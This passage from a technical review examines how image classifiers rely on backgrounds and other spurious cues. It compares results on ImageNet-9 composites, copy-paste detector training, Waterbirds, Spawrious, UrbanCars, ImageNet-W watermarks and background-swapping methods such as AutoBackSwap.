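| Only-BG-T | 49.1 | 47.9 | 45.8 | 17.1 | 11.5 | 19.2 | 40.8 | 50.3 | 38.5 |
| Only-BG-B | 42.1 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 15.4 | 10.4 | 21.4 | 37.9 | 42.5 | 54.3 |

Training on Mixed-Rand amounts to swapping the background of every picture. The network trained this way scores 22.3 points higher on Mixed-Next and 18.0 points higher on Mixed-Rand than the network trained on the original photographs. (The 18.0 comes from the paper's table, but the paper's text gives 17.3.) Its background gap is close to zero, and its accuracy varies by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that show the right object. On the original photographs, however, it reaches only 73.2%, 12.7 points below the network trained on them.

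The network in the Mixed-Same row is the control for familiarity with cut-outs, because it trained on just as many of them while the background still predicted the class. It scores 51.4% on Mixed-Rand, 2.2 points below the network that never trained on a composite, and beats that network by only 0.6 points even on Mixed-Same pictures. With 4,050 test pictures, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.7 to 0.8 points. So familiarity with the artefacts gave almost no benefit on this benchmark, and the 18-point gain came from breaking the link between background and class.

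In the same row, the Mixed-Same network, which was not trained to ignore backgrounds, also loses 10.9 points on the original photographs. Most of the Mixed-Rand network's 12.7-point loss therefore seems to come from training only on composites, with their damaged outlines and lost scenery, and only about two points from ignoring the background. Training on both photographs and composites might avoid much of this loss, but the matrix includes no network trained on such a mixture.

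Training on more photographs also gives a similar score. The IN-9L network reaches 75.6% on Mixed-Rand, 4.1 points above the network trained on Mixed-Rand, but still has a background gap of 14.3 points. A network can therefore be highly accurate on random backgrounds while relying heavily on the background, if it also recognises the objects well.

A network trained on pasted images can still rely on backgrounds if they predict the class. The Mixed-Next network was trained on composites in which the background always comes from the class after the object's. It scores 78.1% on Mixed-Next and 48.5% on Mixed-Same, so it learned the shifted pairing as a shortcut. On images of tiled background alone it scores 8.2%, below chance, as expected of a network that answers with the neighbouring class.

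In the background-only pictures, the black rectangle or tiled patch that covers the object still shows roughly how large it was, and size differs between classes. In the matrix, a network trained on Only-FG, which contains no scenery, scores about 23% on the background-only sets, against 11% for guessing. The Mixed-Rand network scores about 15%. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reach 42% to 49% on the original photographs, so size explains only part of what they learned.

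### Detectors that learn the paste border

Training on composites can clearly harm object detectors, which find the objects in a scene and draw a box around each. In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) wanted to train a detector for particular household products without labelling photographs by hand. They took pictures from a collection with 600 views of each product, cut the products out with a segmentation network, and pasted them at random positions onto 1,548 background photographs of indoor scenes. They then tested the detector on photographs of real kitchens that they had not used to make the composites or train the detector.

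They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding every object with few false alarms. A detection counts if the overlap of the predicted and true rectangles is at least half of their combined area. The experiment varied only how the pasted edge was treated:

| Treatment of the pasted edge | mAP on kitchen photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
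| Gaussian blurring of the edge | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending, which matches the object's light to the scene | 58.4 |
| A mixture of all treatments | 72.4 |
| Each scene rendered with every treatment | 73.7 |

The last row is 7.8 points above the first. Dwibedi and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. If every object in the training pictures has a hard edge, a detector can find objects by their edges and learns less about what the products look like. The shortcut fails on the kitchen photographs, which contain no such edges. Showing the same scene with several kinds of edge teaches the detector to ignore the edge.

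The scores for single treatments fit this account only in part. Blurring raised the score by 3.0 points, but Poisson blending lowered it by 7.5, and accuracy on one packet of rice fell from 57.7 to 20.7. A detector that always trains on one kind of blending can learn the marks of that blending. Poisson blending also damages the objects, and *DeePaste* (Kassel and Werman, 2021) reports that it often hides large parts of them. Mixing the treatments also had uneven effects, raising accuracy on a tube of crisps by 24 points but lowering it on a box of cereal by one.

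Kassel and Werman repeated the experiment with a more precise manipulation. They removed a thin band of pixels along the border between object and scene and had a neural network, trained on the background photographs and product pictures, repaint it. This raised the mAP from 65.2 to 73.7, and adding the repainted pictures to the mixture of other treatments raised the mixture's score from 73.9 to 77.8. Because only the band changed, the 8.5-point gain shows that the problem is at the border. Their figures for the older treatments are within 1.5 points of the originals, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, although neither paper reports the spread between repeated runs.

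Some recent detection work still leaves the pasted border untreated. Araya-Martinez, Mohan and Lambrecht (2026), in *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes*, trained a detector for car parts on 200 synthetic images, half of them with parts pasted onto generated backgrounds. In single runs on real photographs, it scored 73.9 on a stricter version of mAP, against 69.7 for a detector trained only on computer renderings. They name breaks in light and colour at the pasted edge as a known weakness but did not test blending.

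The detection results and the ImageNet-9 matrix are compatible because the border carries different information in the two tasks. In detection, it marks where an object is, which the network has to predict. In Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, every picture has a border, so its presence doesn't help predict the class. The same is true of Waterbirds. A classifier could still learn to rely on borders if an augmentation pasted some classes more often than others. For example, if someone added pasted cows in deserts but no pasted camels to a set of ordinary photographs, a network could learn to associate hard edges with cows. Pasting every class at the same rate, or varying the edges as Dwibedi and colleagues did, would address this.

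### Grading the mismatch

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand offer two degrees of mismatch between object and background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured many more with the ImageNet-OOC1k benchmark. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with a neural network, and checked every result by eye. They then used hand-quality outlines to cut out 12,321 objects in 918 classes, and pasted objects at random positions and sizes onto 260 of the backgrounds. They ran 35 trained networks on all 953,862 of the resulting composites.

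Their measure of mismatch comes from the last layer of a classifier, which holds one list of weights u for each class. If two classes have similar weights, the classifier treats them as similar. The distance between classes i and j is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

which Bersch and colleagues standardised and averaged over ten classifiers. For each background, they ranked all classes by distance from the class of the object that had originally stood there. A low rank means that the pasted object resembles the original one.

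Accuracy fell steadily as the rank rose. The 35 networks lost 14.5 points on average between the 25 nearest and the 25 farthest ranks, with individual losses ranging from about 9 to 19 points. As a control, Bersch and colleagues pasted the objects onto black, white and random-noise backgrounds. Accuracy on these pictures was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs and varied little with the choice of background. An edge against black looks very different from an edge against noise, so the strength of the edge probably matters little for these networks. The drop of 12 to 16 points still combines the effect of losing helpful scenery with the effect of cutting the object out.

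Bersch and colleagues tested for artefacts in some detail. The decline could be spurious if, say, objects at high ranks happened to be smaller or more poorly cut out. They measured 18 properties of each composite, among them the object's size, its distance from the image border and the complexity of its outline. None had a correlation with rank above 0.027 in size. They then fitted a regression for each network,

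$$\text{correct}_i = \beta\,\text{rank}_i + \gamma \cdot v_i + a_{\text{background}(i)} + c_{\text{object}(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

where correct is 1 if the network's answer for composite i is right and 0 otherwise, v holds the measurements of position and size, a is a baseline for each background and c a baseline for each cut-out. The baselines absorb the fact that some scenes and some cut-outs are harder than others. The slope β is what remains for mismatch to explain.

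| Controls in the regression | Median slope over 35 networks, points per 100 ranks |
|---|---|
| None | −0.93 |
| Position and size | −0.98 |
| Position, size and backgrounds | −0.98 |
| Position, size, backgrounds and cut-outs | −0.61 |

When the regression accounts for differences between cut-outs, the slope shrinks by about a third, and the average decline goes from 14.5 to 9.9 points. The slope remains negative for all 35 networks, with confidence intervals that exclude zero.

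To test the effect of the paste border, Bersch and colleagues reconstructed a separate sample of 30,000 composites and measured the jump in brightness and colour across each object's edge. Adding these measurements to the regression moved the median slope on that sample from −0.585 to −0.583, so border contrast does not explain why accuracy falls with mismatch. The test does not show how much borders lower accuracy equally across all ranks. Bersch and colleagues also warn against reading the difference between original photographs and the nearest composites as an effect of mismatch, since it may include the effect of pasting.

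The steady decline also depends on how one defines distance. Accuracy again declined steadily with distances from classifiers built on three networks trained without labels. With distances based on the visual similarity of example pictures, accuracy fell and then rose, ending about two points above where it started. Distances based on an English dictionary of word relations also gave a U-shaped curve. Mismatch harms these networks in proportion to how far apart their classifiers place the classes, which may differ from how out of place an object looks to a person.

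### Matched pairs on Waterbirds

*How Far Is Too Far?* compares averages over many composites, while Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared pictures one pair at a time. They used Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a benchmark of pasted cars whose background and neighbouring object both hint at the label. For each picture x they made a partner, written x without q, that has the same foreground but lacks one of the misleading cues q. They did this with the benchmarks' own pasting procedures, removing the cue or drawing a new one at random. Both members of a pair are therefore composites of the same make, so an artefact that affects them equally drops out of the comparison, as it does in the background gap. The effect of the cue is

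$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})$$

where z_c is the network's score for the class c that it chose for the original picture.

They kept only pairs with an effect of at least 0.5 and excluded those with obvious signs of editing. Their supplementary material compares other ways of removing the cue. Because they selected pairs by effect size, the pairs show what happens inside a network that uses the background, but not how often networks use it.

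Wang and Lu then tested how deep into a network the cue's effect still depends on the cue's original location. At a given layer, they replaced the values at that location with those from the partner picture and let the network finish its computation. If this undid most of the cue's effect, the effect still depended on that location. In 86% to 93% of pairs, the replacement eventually undid at most a fifth of the effect for at least three layers in a row. The median depth at which this began was 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the benchmark and the type of network. By then, information about the background had spread to other parts of the representation, so correcting the original location was no longer enough.

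They also tested the effect of removing the misleading background. An ordinarily trained network reached 75.8% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. Removing the background cue from the pictures before the network processed them raised this to 85.7%, but lowered accuracy on pictures with the usual pairing of bird and background from 98.1% to 93.0%. The cue thus accounts for about ten points of worst-group error, and about 14% of that group is still misclassified without it. Hard-to-recognise birds, traces of editing and the mislabelled species could all contribute to these errors, but the experiment does not measure how much each one does.

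Wang and Lu used the same pairs to build a method that corrects the network's internal values at a suitable layer. It reached 93.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 91.0% for group DRO. However, the method learns from partner pictures made by the benchmark's own pasting procedure, and it receives the bird's outline at test time. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on photographs, which have no such partners.

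### From composites to photographs

Controls of this kind compare composites with other composites, so they can show that the background's class changes a network's answers when everything else about the pasting is equal. They don't measure how large the effect would be without pasting, and some of the best-known ImageNet-9 figures measure this less directly than they seem to.

Xiao and colleagues report that a network trained on the originals needs the background to classify about 35% of pictures correctly. They counted photographs that the network classifies correctly but whose Mixed-Rand version it gets wrong. This comparison doesn't control for pasting artefacts. The same network loses 12.2 points of accuracy between the originals and Mixed-Same, where the background still has the right class, so damage from cutting and pasting probably accounts for part of the 35%. They also found that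 for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made a network predict the background's class. That figure uses the worst of many backgrounds for each object, which would rarely occur in a real photograph.

Backgrounds in ImageNet photographs often help the network and rarely mislead it. In about 3% of the original photographs, the network recognised the object on a random background but misclassified the full picture, giving the same wrong answer as for the background alone. This pattern is expected when training and test photographs come from the same collection, and it explains how a network can have a 20-point background gap and still score 86% on the originals. The balance would change for photographs from places where objects do not appear in their usual scenes.

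The measured effect also depends on the mix of scenes. On 76 of the 260 backgrounds in ImageNet-OOC1k, accuracy rose as the pasted object became less like the original one. These backgrounds were more often streets, rooms and other human surroundings than natural landscapes. The average effect over composites with a balanced choice of backgrounds can therefore differ in size from the effect in a particular collection of photographs, and for some scenes in direction.

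Bersch and colleagues also note that their controls can hold size, position and edges constant but cannot fully separate a mismatch in meaning from a mismatch in appearance. A fish pasted onto a sofa is out of place, and its underwater lighting and viewing angle also do not match the room.

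## Later benchmarks made with image generators or with several planted cues

An image generator can draw an object and its surroundings together, so the light on the object matches the scene and there is no cut edge between them. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses one to build a successor to Waterbirds with dogs instead of birds. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) keeps the pasting but plants two misleading cues in each picture, and adds a test for a cue unrelated to backgrounds. These benchmarks have less in common with background swapping than Waterbirds does in how they are made, but some overlap remains, and using a generator introduces a new one.

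### How Spawrious is made

Every Spawrious picture shows a bulldog, dachshund, labrador or corgi in a desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach or mountain setting. Lynch and colleagues wrote a prompt template with slots for breed, setting, fur colour, pose and time of day, and gave the filled-in prompts to Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model. The model sometimes left the dog out, so they captioned the pictures with another network and kept only those whose captions contained key words such as "dog". A search for "dog" would not catch a dog of the wrong breed, so some breed labels may be wrong. The benchmark has 152,064 pictures.

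The design of Spawrious responds to several complaints about Waterbirds. Group DRO already reached 90.5% worst-group accuracy on it, which left little room for improvement. It has only two classes, so a classifier is often right by chance. Landbirds far outnumber waterbirds, and Idrissi and colleagues had shown that balancing the classes removes most of the difficulty, so Spawrious has equal numbers of each breed. Waterbirds also ties each label to a single background type, and its test set contains only bird and background combinations that appear in training. None of these complaints concerns pasting or the resemblance between the test and an augmentation.

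Spawrious has two settings, each with three difficulty levels. The table shows the easy level of both.

| Breed | One-to-one, training | One-to-one, test | Many-to-many, training | Many-to-many, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Desert, some beach | Dirt | Dirt, jungle | Snow, beach |
| Dachshund | Jungle, some beach | Snow | Dirt, jungle | Snow, beach |
| Labrador | Dirt, some beach | Desert | Snow, beach | Dirt, jungle |
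| Corgi | Snow, some beach | Jungle | Snow, beach | Dirt, jungle |

In the one-to-one setting, each breed has its own background, and all four breeds also share one more. The training data come in two parts, with 97% of each breed on its own background in the first and 87% in the second. A method can use this difference as a hint that the background is unreliable. In the many-to-many setting, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another pair. In training, the background always narrows the answer to the correct pair of breeds, so Group DRO has no exceptions to give more weight to. The test swaps the two pairs of backgrounds, so the background always indicates the wrong pair of breeds.

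A classifier that used only the background would get every picture in the table's test sets wrong, but it would get half the pictures in the balanced Waterbirds test right.

Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how well ERM did on different combinations, most of them found by random search, and offer no theory of why some are harder. The order of difficulty therefore doesn't hold for every network. A ResNet-50 trained with ERM scored higher on the hard many-to-many level (58.7%) than on the medium one (53.1%).

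### Baseline results on Spawrious

Lynch and colleagues tested six training methods, all of which scored 98% to 99% on new pictures with the training backgrounds. The table gives percentage accuracy on the shifted test sets for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. CORAL penalises differences between the training parts in the mean and covariance of the network's features. The last three rows come from a later rerun by Roder and Schweighofer, and the average in each is calculated from that row's six scores.

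| Method | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 76.6 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 53.1 | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 80.6 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 72.6 |
| CORAL | 89.7 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 77.5 |
| ERM, rerun | 93.3 | 80.8 | 87.9 | 93.0 | 80.4 | 74.9 | 85.1 |
| Group DRO, rerun | 95.1 | 86.9 | 90.5 | 92.2 | 79.0 | 71.5 | 85.9 |
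| CORAL, rerun | 94.7 | 83.1 | 88.6 | 93.2 | 81.7 | 74.0 | 85.9 |

In the original Spawrious experiments, CORAL was the best method on average and beat ERM by 7.3 points. In the rerun, it beat ERM by 0.8 points, and ERM scored higher than any method had in the original. The two groups chose their training settings differently, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A gain over ERM on Spawrious is therefore weak evidence that a method helps unless the same people trained both models.

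The choice of pretrained network can matter even more. In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025), training on the full Spawrious data gave 81% test accuracy with DINO-v2 and 37% with MoCo-v3, both of which had learned without labels. Guessing would give 25%.

The errors seem to come from reliance on the background. In the hard one-to-one level, ERM's most common mistake was labeling dachshunds as labradors. The test dachshunds were shown in snow, as were most of the training labradors.

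Average accuracy can hide poor performance on one group. In Roder and Schweighofer's rerun of the medium one-to-one level, ERM had 80.8% accuracy overall but 34.5% on its worst group. With four groups of equal size, the other three must average about 96%.

Roder and Schweighofer built *Spurious Vehicles*, a synthetic many-to-many benchmark with four vehicle types and four settings. ERM scored 37.9% overall and 9.5% on the worst group, and group DRO did no better.

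### A shared generator as a new overlap

Spawrious has no segmentation masks, so a background-swap method has to estimate each dog's outline. The pictures it makes have cut edges, which the test pictures lack because their dogs aren't pasted in. On Waterbirds, both the training and test pictures have such edges. Any gain from swapping on Spawrious therefore can't come from the model getting used to pasted images, and training on them may even hurt.

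The test proportions differ too, because swapping makes breed and background independent, whereas in the Spawrious test the background is strongly related to the breed, in a different way from training. The augmentation still produces the combinations that the test requires. In the easy one-to-one level, no training bulldog stands on dirt, but a method that draws new backgrounds by random label will put about 23% of its bulldogs there. The training and test dirt scenes are also of the same kind, because Stable Diffusion generated them from the same prompts. The medium one-to-one level has an exception, because its corgis are tested in snow and none of its training pictures show snow.

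An augmentation that generates new scenes or redraws the whole picture could also share the generator's look with Spawrious. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) reports that classifiers easily separate real images from the output of diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. As a check, the same kinds of classifier were tested on two sets of images from one source and scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

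Several generators share some of these traces. In *Detecting Images Generated by Diffusers* (2023), detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images also recognised images from GLIDE, another generator, on one of two image collections, but detectors trained on GLIDE images did poorly on Stable Diffusion images. Using a different generator for the augmentation may therefore reduce the overlap without removing it.

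In *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) came closest to measuring how using the same generator for training and test pictures affects a score. They used Stable Diffusion v1.5 to make 1.3 million training pictures and 50,000 test pictures of the ImageNet classes. They then trained one network on only real ImageNet pictures and another on the real and generated pictures together.

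| Training data for a ResNeXt-101 | Accuracy on real test pictures | Accuracy on generated test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 79.3 | 55.9 |
| Real and generated | 80.4 | 89.0 |

Training on the generated pictures raised accuracy by 33.1 points on test images from the same generator and by 1.1 points on real ones. Part of the larger gain may come from shared content, since the training and test pictures used the same 80 prompt templates, including some for sketches and other artistic renditions. The generated pictures also raised a ResNeXt-50's accuracy by about 15 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of real sketches, but lowered it by one to two points on two newer sets of photographs.

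The experiment has no misleading backgrounds and only one test generator, so it doesn't show how much of a gain on Spawrious would come from the augmented images looking like the test images. No published study appears to have measured this. Doing so would require evaluating the same augmentation on two versions of the same test made with different generators.

The choice of generator may also give some of the tested networks an advantage. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, scored 92% to 97% on the six Spawrious test sets and 60% on Waterbirds without any training on either benchmark. They attribute its success on Spawrious to the many dog pictures in its training data and to the absence of strong links between breed and background. Bansal and Grover's results suggest that the generator may also have contributed, since Stable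 Diffusion uses a CLIP encoder to interpret its prompts. CLIP was 3.6 points more accurate on their generated pictures than on real ones, while four networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs were 17 to 23 points less accurate.

### Two planted cues in UrbanCars

Each UrbanCars image shows a car in the centre, a second object to its right and a background scene. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Li and colleagues cut the cars out of Stanford Cars images with a segmentation network. The backgrounds come from the Places dataset and include alleys and crosswalks for the city and forest and desert roads for the country. The second objects come from the LVIS dataset, with fireplugs and stop signs as urban objects and cows, horses and sheep as country ones.

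The background matches the car's label in 95% of the 8,000 training pictures, and the second object independently matches it in 95%. Both cues match in 90.25% of pictures, only the background in 4.75%, only the object in another 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%. The validation and test sets are balanced. Li and colleagues averaged accuracy over these four combinations, weighted by how common each is in training, and measured how far accuracy falls below that average when the background, the object or both fail to match. The losses below are in percentage points, and all networks are ResNet-50s.

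| Method | Average accuracy | Loss, background mismatched | Loss, object mismatched | Loss, both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| CF+F | 96.8 | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
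| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With ERM, the accuracy losses from mismatching each cue alone add up to 26.5 points, but mismatching both lowers accuracy by 69.2 points. When one cue still matches, it makes up for most of the harm from the other. When neither matches, accuracy falls to 28.4%, well below guessing.

The group DRO results show most clearly that fixing one cue can worsen another. When the method received only background labels, the background loss fell to 4.2 points but the object loss rose to 26.9. With only object labels, the reverse happened. The dataset's construction suggests why, since group DRO with background labels gives more weight to urban cars on country roads, and 95% of those pictures still have an urban second object. The network can do well on this group by relying on that object, such as a fireplug, instead of the car. Some of the gain remains,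 because the loss with both cues mismatched fell from 69.2 points to about 55.

Several other methods use the mistakes of a partly trained network to guess which training pictures contain misleading cues, and they have a similar problem. After one pass over the data, ERM's answers agreed with the background label 82.6% of the time and with the object label 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When EIIL, one of these methods, used the network from the first pass, it reduced the background loss to 4.2 points, but the object loss rose to 24.7. When it used the network from the second pass, the background loss rose to 21.5 and the object loss fell to 6.8.

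CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and blends the labels, nearly tripled the background loss. CF+F adds copies of the training pictures with noise around the car, and copies with the car greyed out, which teach the network not to recognise the class without it. It almost removed the object loss and cut the combined loss to 19.4 points. Li and colleagues count CF+F among the methods that amplify background reliance, but the increase is 0.7 points. That is smaller than the sampling error of around three points implied by the 500 test pictures they report, about 125 for each combination of cues.

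The paper's own method, Last Layer Ensemble, did best. It trains a separate final layer for each type of augmented picture and one for the originals, all on the same features. Another classifier estimates which type a test picture resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the augmentations use the dataset's masks to paste cars and objects onto backgrounds from the other class.

Swapping backgrounds on UrbanCars repeats much of the benchmark's own construction, as it does on Waterbirds. Both benchmarks use masks to paste objects onto scenes from Places, and both have a balanced test set. The second cue in UrbanCars, an added object such as a cow, doesn't necessarily make swapping harder. If a method cuts out only the car and treats all other pixels as background, it replaces the cow along with the road. The second cue remains only if the method keeps both objects as foreground.

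### A cue that background swapping does not touch

ImageNet-W tests a cue that Li and colleagues found in ImageNet itself. Many training pictures of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or its contact person, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. Li and colleagues made the test by laying a half-transparent line of Chinese text across every ImageNet validation picture. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Its accuracy on real cartons rose by 40 points, so the text was making it more likely to answer "carton". The average drop over a range of networks was 10.7 points.

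The drop in accuracy depends on the watermark's text. When Li and colleagues compared alternatives, ResNet-50 lost 26.6 points with the characters they chose, 12.3 with Korean text, 6.4 with an English word and 2.7 with Japanese. They chose the text that lowered accuracy most and looked most like the training watermarks, so the 26.6-point drop is close to a worst case.

They also tested augmentations on ImageNet, training only the last layer of a ResNet-50. The background gap in the table is from ImageNet-9.

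| Augmentation | Accuracy lost to watermark | Accuracy gained on cartons | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 5.2 |
| Random watermarks | 5.8 | 14 | 5.3 |
| Changed textures | 25.9 | 36 | 5.7 |
| Swapped backgrounds | 25.0 | 36 | 4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 3.8 |

Swapping backgrounds left the watermark problem almost unchanged, as one would expect, because the watermark lies over the carton and stays with it when a method cuts out the carton and moves it. Li and colleagues conclude that the swaps increase reliance on the watermark, but this rests on the carton column, where the figure rose from 30 to 36. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so the increase is three pictures, and the loss over all classes fell slightly. The evidence that fixing one cue worsens another is much stronger on UrbanCars.

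Pretraining produced a larger trade-off. A vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion images, with only its last layer trained on ImageNet, lost far less accuracy on artistic renditions of objects than one trained on ImageNet alone (19.8 points against 50.4). But its background gap was nearly twice as large (10.4 points against 5.4). When all layers of the same pretrained network were fine-tuned on ImageNet, the gap was 4.4 points.

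The test pictures in ImageNet-W are photographs with text on top, without the masks, pasted objects or replacement scenes used in background swapping. They do resemble the training images made by the watermark augmentation. Li and colleagues varied the position, size and wording of the training watermarks to avoid an exact match with the test, but they used Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, which are similar to those in the test. Mintun and colleagues found with image corruptions that a few similar training examples can raise a test score. A test with watermarks in an unrelated script would show how much of the 19.6-point improvement depends on that similarity.

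Watermarks have remained a problem in later work. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports ImageNet pictures in which the regions that mattered most to a transformer were on a watermark rather than the labelled object.

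## What background-swapping methods score on synthetic benchmarks

Methods that alter backgrounds score far above ERM when the misleading cue is the scenery, but swapping backgrounds cannot remove a cue attached to the object, such as the watermark on the cartons. These methods also copy the way the benchmark was built to different degrees, from filling the background with noise to pasting birds from the same collection onto scenes from the same database.

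### Filling in the object or its surroundings

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, altered training pictures in two ways. Let r be a mask that equals 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and let x̂ be some filling. A factual picture keeps the object and replaces the background, and a counterfactual picture does the reverse:

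$$x_F = r\odot x + (1-r)\odot \hat x, \qquad x_{CF} = (1-r)\odot x + r\odot \hat x$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The factual picture keeps its label y. The counterfactual picture gets the label "not y", since a lake with the duck removed is no longer a picture of a duck. The network then minimises three terms together:

$$L = -\log P(y\mid x) - \log P(y\mid x_F) - \log\big(1-P(y\mid x_{CF})\big)$$

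The filling could be flat grey, coloured noise, the region's own pixels shuffled, tiles of background, or the output of CAGAN, a network trained to fill holes in pictures. For factual pictures, it could also be the background from a picture of another class. Chang and colleagues call this Mixed-Rand, after the ImageNet-9 test set that works the same way.

They left Mixed-Rand out of their ImageNet-9 comparison because two of the test sets are built the same way, which they wrote would give it "an unfair advantage". Including it would probably have improved their results, since training on Mixed-Rand pictures raised Mixed-Rand accuracy by 18 points in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. The best remaining single filling, shuffled pixels, raised Mixed-Rand accuracy from 51.5% to 57.1%. Accuracy on Mixed-Same also rose, by 2.8 points, so about half of the 5.6-point gain came from a smaller background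 gap and half from better recognition overall.

Another result from that comparison suggests that overlap can also lower a score. Training on counterfactual pictures filled with tiles of scenery left accuracy on the original photographs unchanged but cut accuracy on Mixed-Same from 71.0% to 58.8%. Xiao and colleagues made their backgrounds by tiling in the same way. A network that has learned that tiled scenery from one class indicates a different class would be misled by Mixed-Same, where every object has a tiled background from its own class. Chang and colleagues note only that this filling did poorly on ImageNet-9 and well elsewhere.

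For these results, the Waterbirds test set was divided into an Original half, with the usual pairing of bird and background, and a Flip half, with the pairing reversed. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Original | Flip |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.4 | 76.1 |
| Factual, noise | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Counterfactual, CAGAN | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| Both | 94.8 | 89.6 |
| Both, with a saliency penalty | 94.8 | 90.6 |

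The saliency penalty discourages the network from changing its prediction when background pixels change slightly. The final gain, which the paper reports as a 19% improvement, is 14.5 percentage points. Flip accuracy is also less strict than worst-group accuracy, because 2,255 of the 2,897 Flip pictures are landbirds and waterbirds over land make up only 22% of the score.

With only two classes, the counterfactual term has a side effect. "Not waterbird" means "landbird", so the loss trains the network to answer "landbird" when it sees a water scene with the waterbird removed. Of the 1,241 training pictures with water backgrounds, 1,057 show waterbirds, so 85% of the emptied water scenes train the network to answer "landbird", and 98% of the emptied land scenes train it to answer "waterbird". The network may partly learn the reverse of the original correlation. This would help on the Flip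 half and hurt on the Original half, which fits the 9.5-point gain and the 3.2-point loss from the counterfactual pictures. Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also tested on ordinary photographs, using Caltech Camera Traps, which has pictures of 15 kinds of animal from fixed cameras. The hardest part of the test uses cameras that supplied no training pictures. Scores are the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On the new cameras, ERM scored 70.2 and Mixed-Rand, the augmentation they had excluded from ImageNet-9, scored 70.8. The standard deviation was about one point, so Mixed-Rand made no measurable difference. The best combination, tiled counterfactuals with the saliency penalty, scored 74.0. Gao and colleagues got a clearer gain from pasting on a different camera-trap collection, so swapping may still help on photographs.

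### How AutoBackSwap works

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* presents Roder and Schweighofer's AutoBackSwap method, which does on Waterbirds what Chang and colleagues chose not to do on ImageNet-9. Its main practical advantage is that it needs very few outlines.

1. One person marks which cells of a 16-by-16 grid contain the bird, in 287 training pictures. This took a little over four hours.
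2. A small network, EfficientNet-B0, learns from these grids to predict which cells of any picture belong to a bird.
3. The detector processes the whole training set with two thresholds. A strict one decides which cells go into the cut-out, so that little of the old scene comes along. A loose one decides which cells to delete from the scene, so that no part of the bird stays behind.
4. An inpainting network, AOT-GAN, fills the hole in each scene.
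5. At each training step, the program draws a bird with its label, then draws one of the class labels at random and a filled scene from a picture with that label. It rescales, shifts and rotates the bird, pastes it onto the scene, and updates the classifier by ordinary ERM.

The classifier trains only on the new composites. The cut-outs follow grid cells, so their edges are blockier than those Sagawa and colleagues made with CUB's masks. The training pictures therefore reproduce the pasted edges in the test pictures only roughly.

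Roder and Schweighofer evaluated it on Waterbirds with the full training set and again without the 240 minority pictures, which left every training waterbird over water and every landbird over land. They used a ResNet-50 and then a vision transformer. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs. DFR retrains only a network's last layer, on data with equal numbers from each group.

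| Method | ResNet-50, all pictures | ResNet-50, no minority | Transformer, all pictures | Transformer, no minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 33.4 | 63.1 | 21.4 |
| ERM, heavy augmentation | 74.3 | 15.9 | 66.0 | 19.4 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 15.1 | 87.7 | 20.9 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 | 80.7 | 20.4 |
| Chang and colleagues, rerun | 85.7 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 45.5 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.8 |

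When the 240 pictures were removed, the ResNet-50's score fell 41.5 points under ERM and 0.8 points under AutoBackSwap. Group DRO and DFR also collapsed, as they must when there are no exceptions to give more weight to. The row for heavy augmentation, which combines CutMix, blending of whole pictures and colour changes, shows that added variety alone does not explain the gain.

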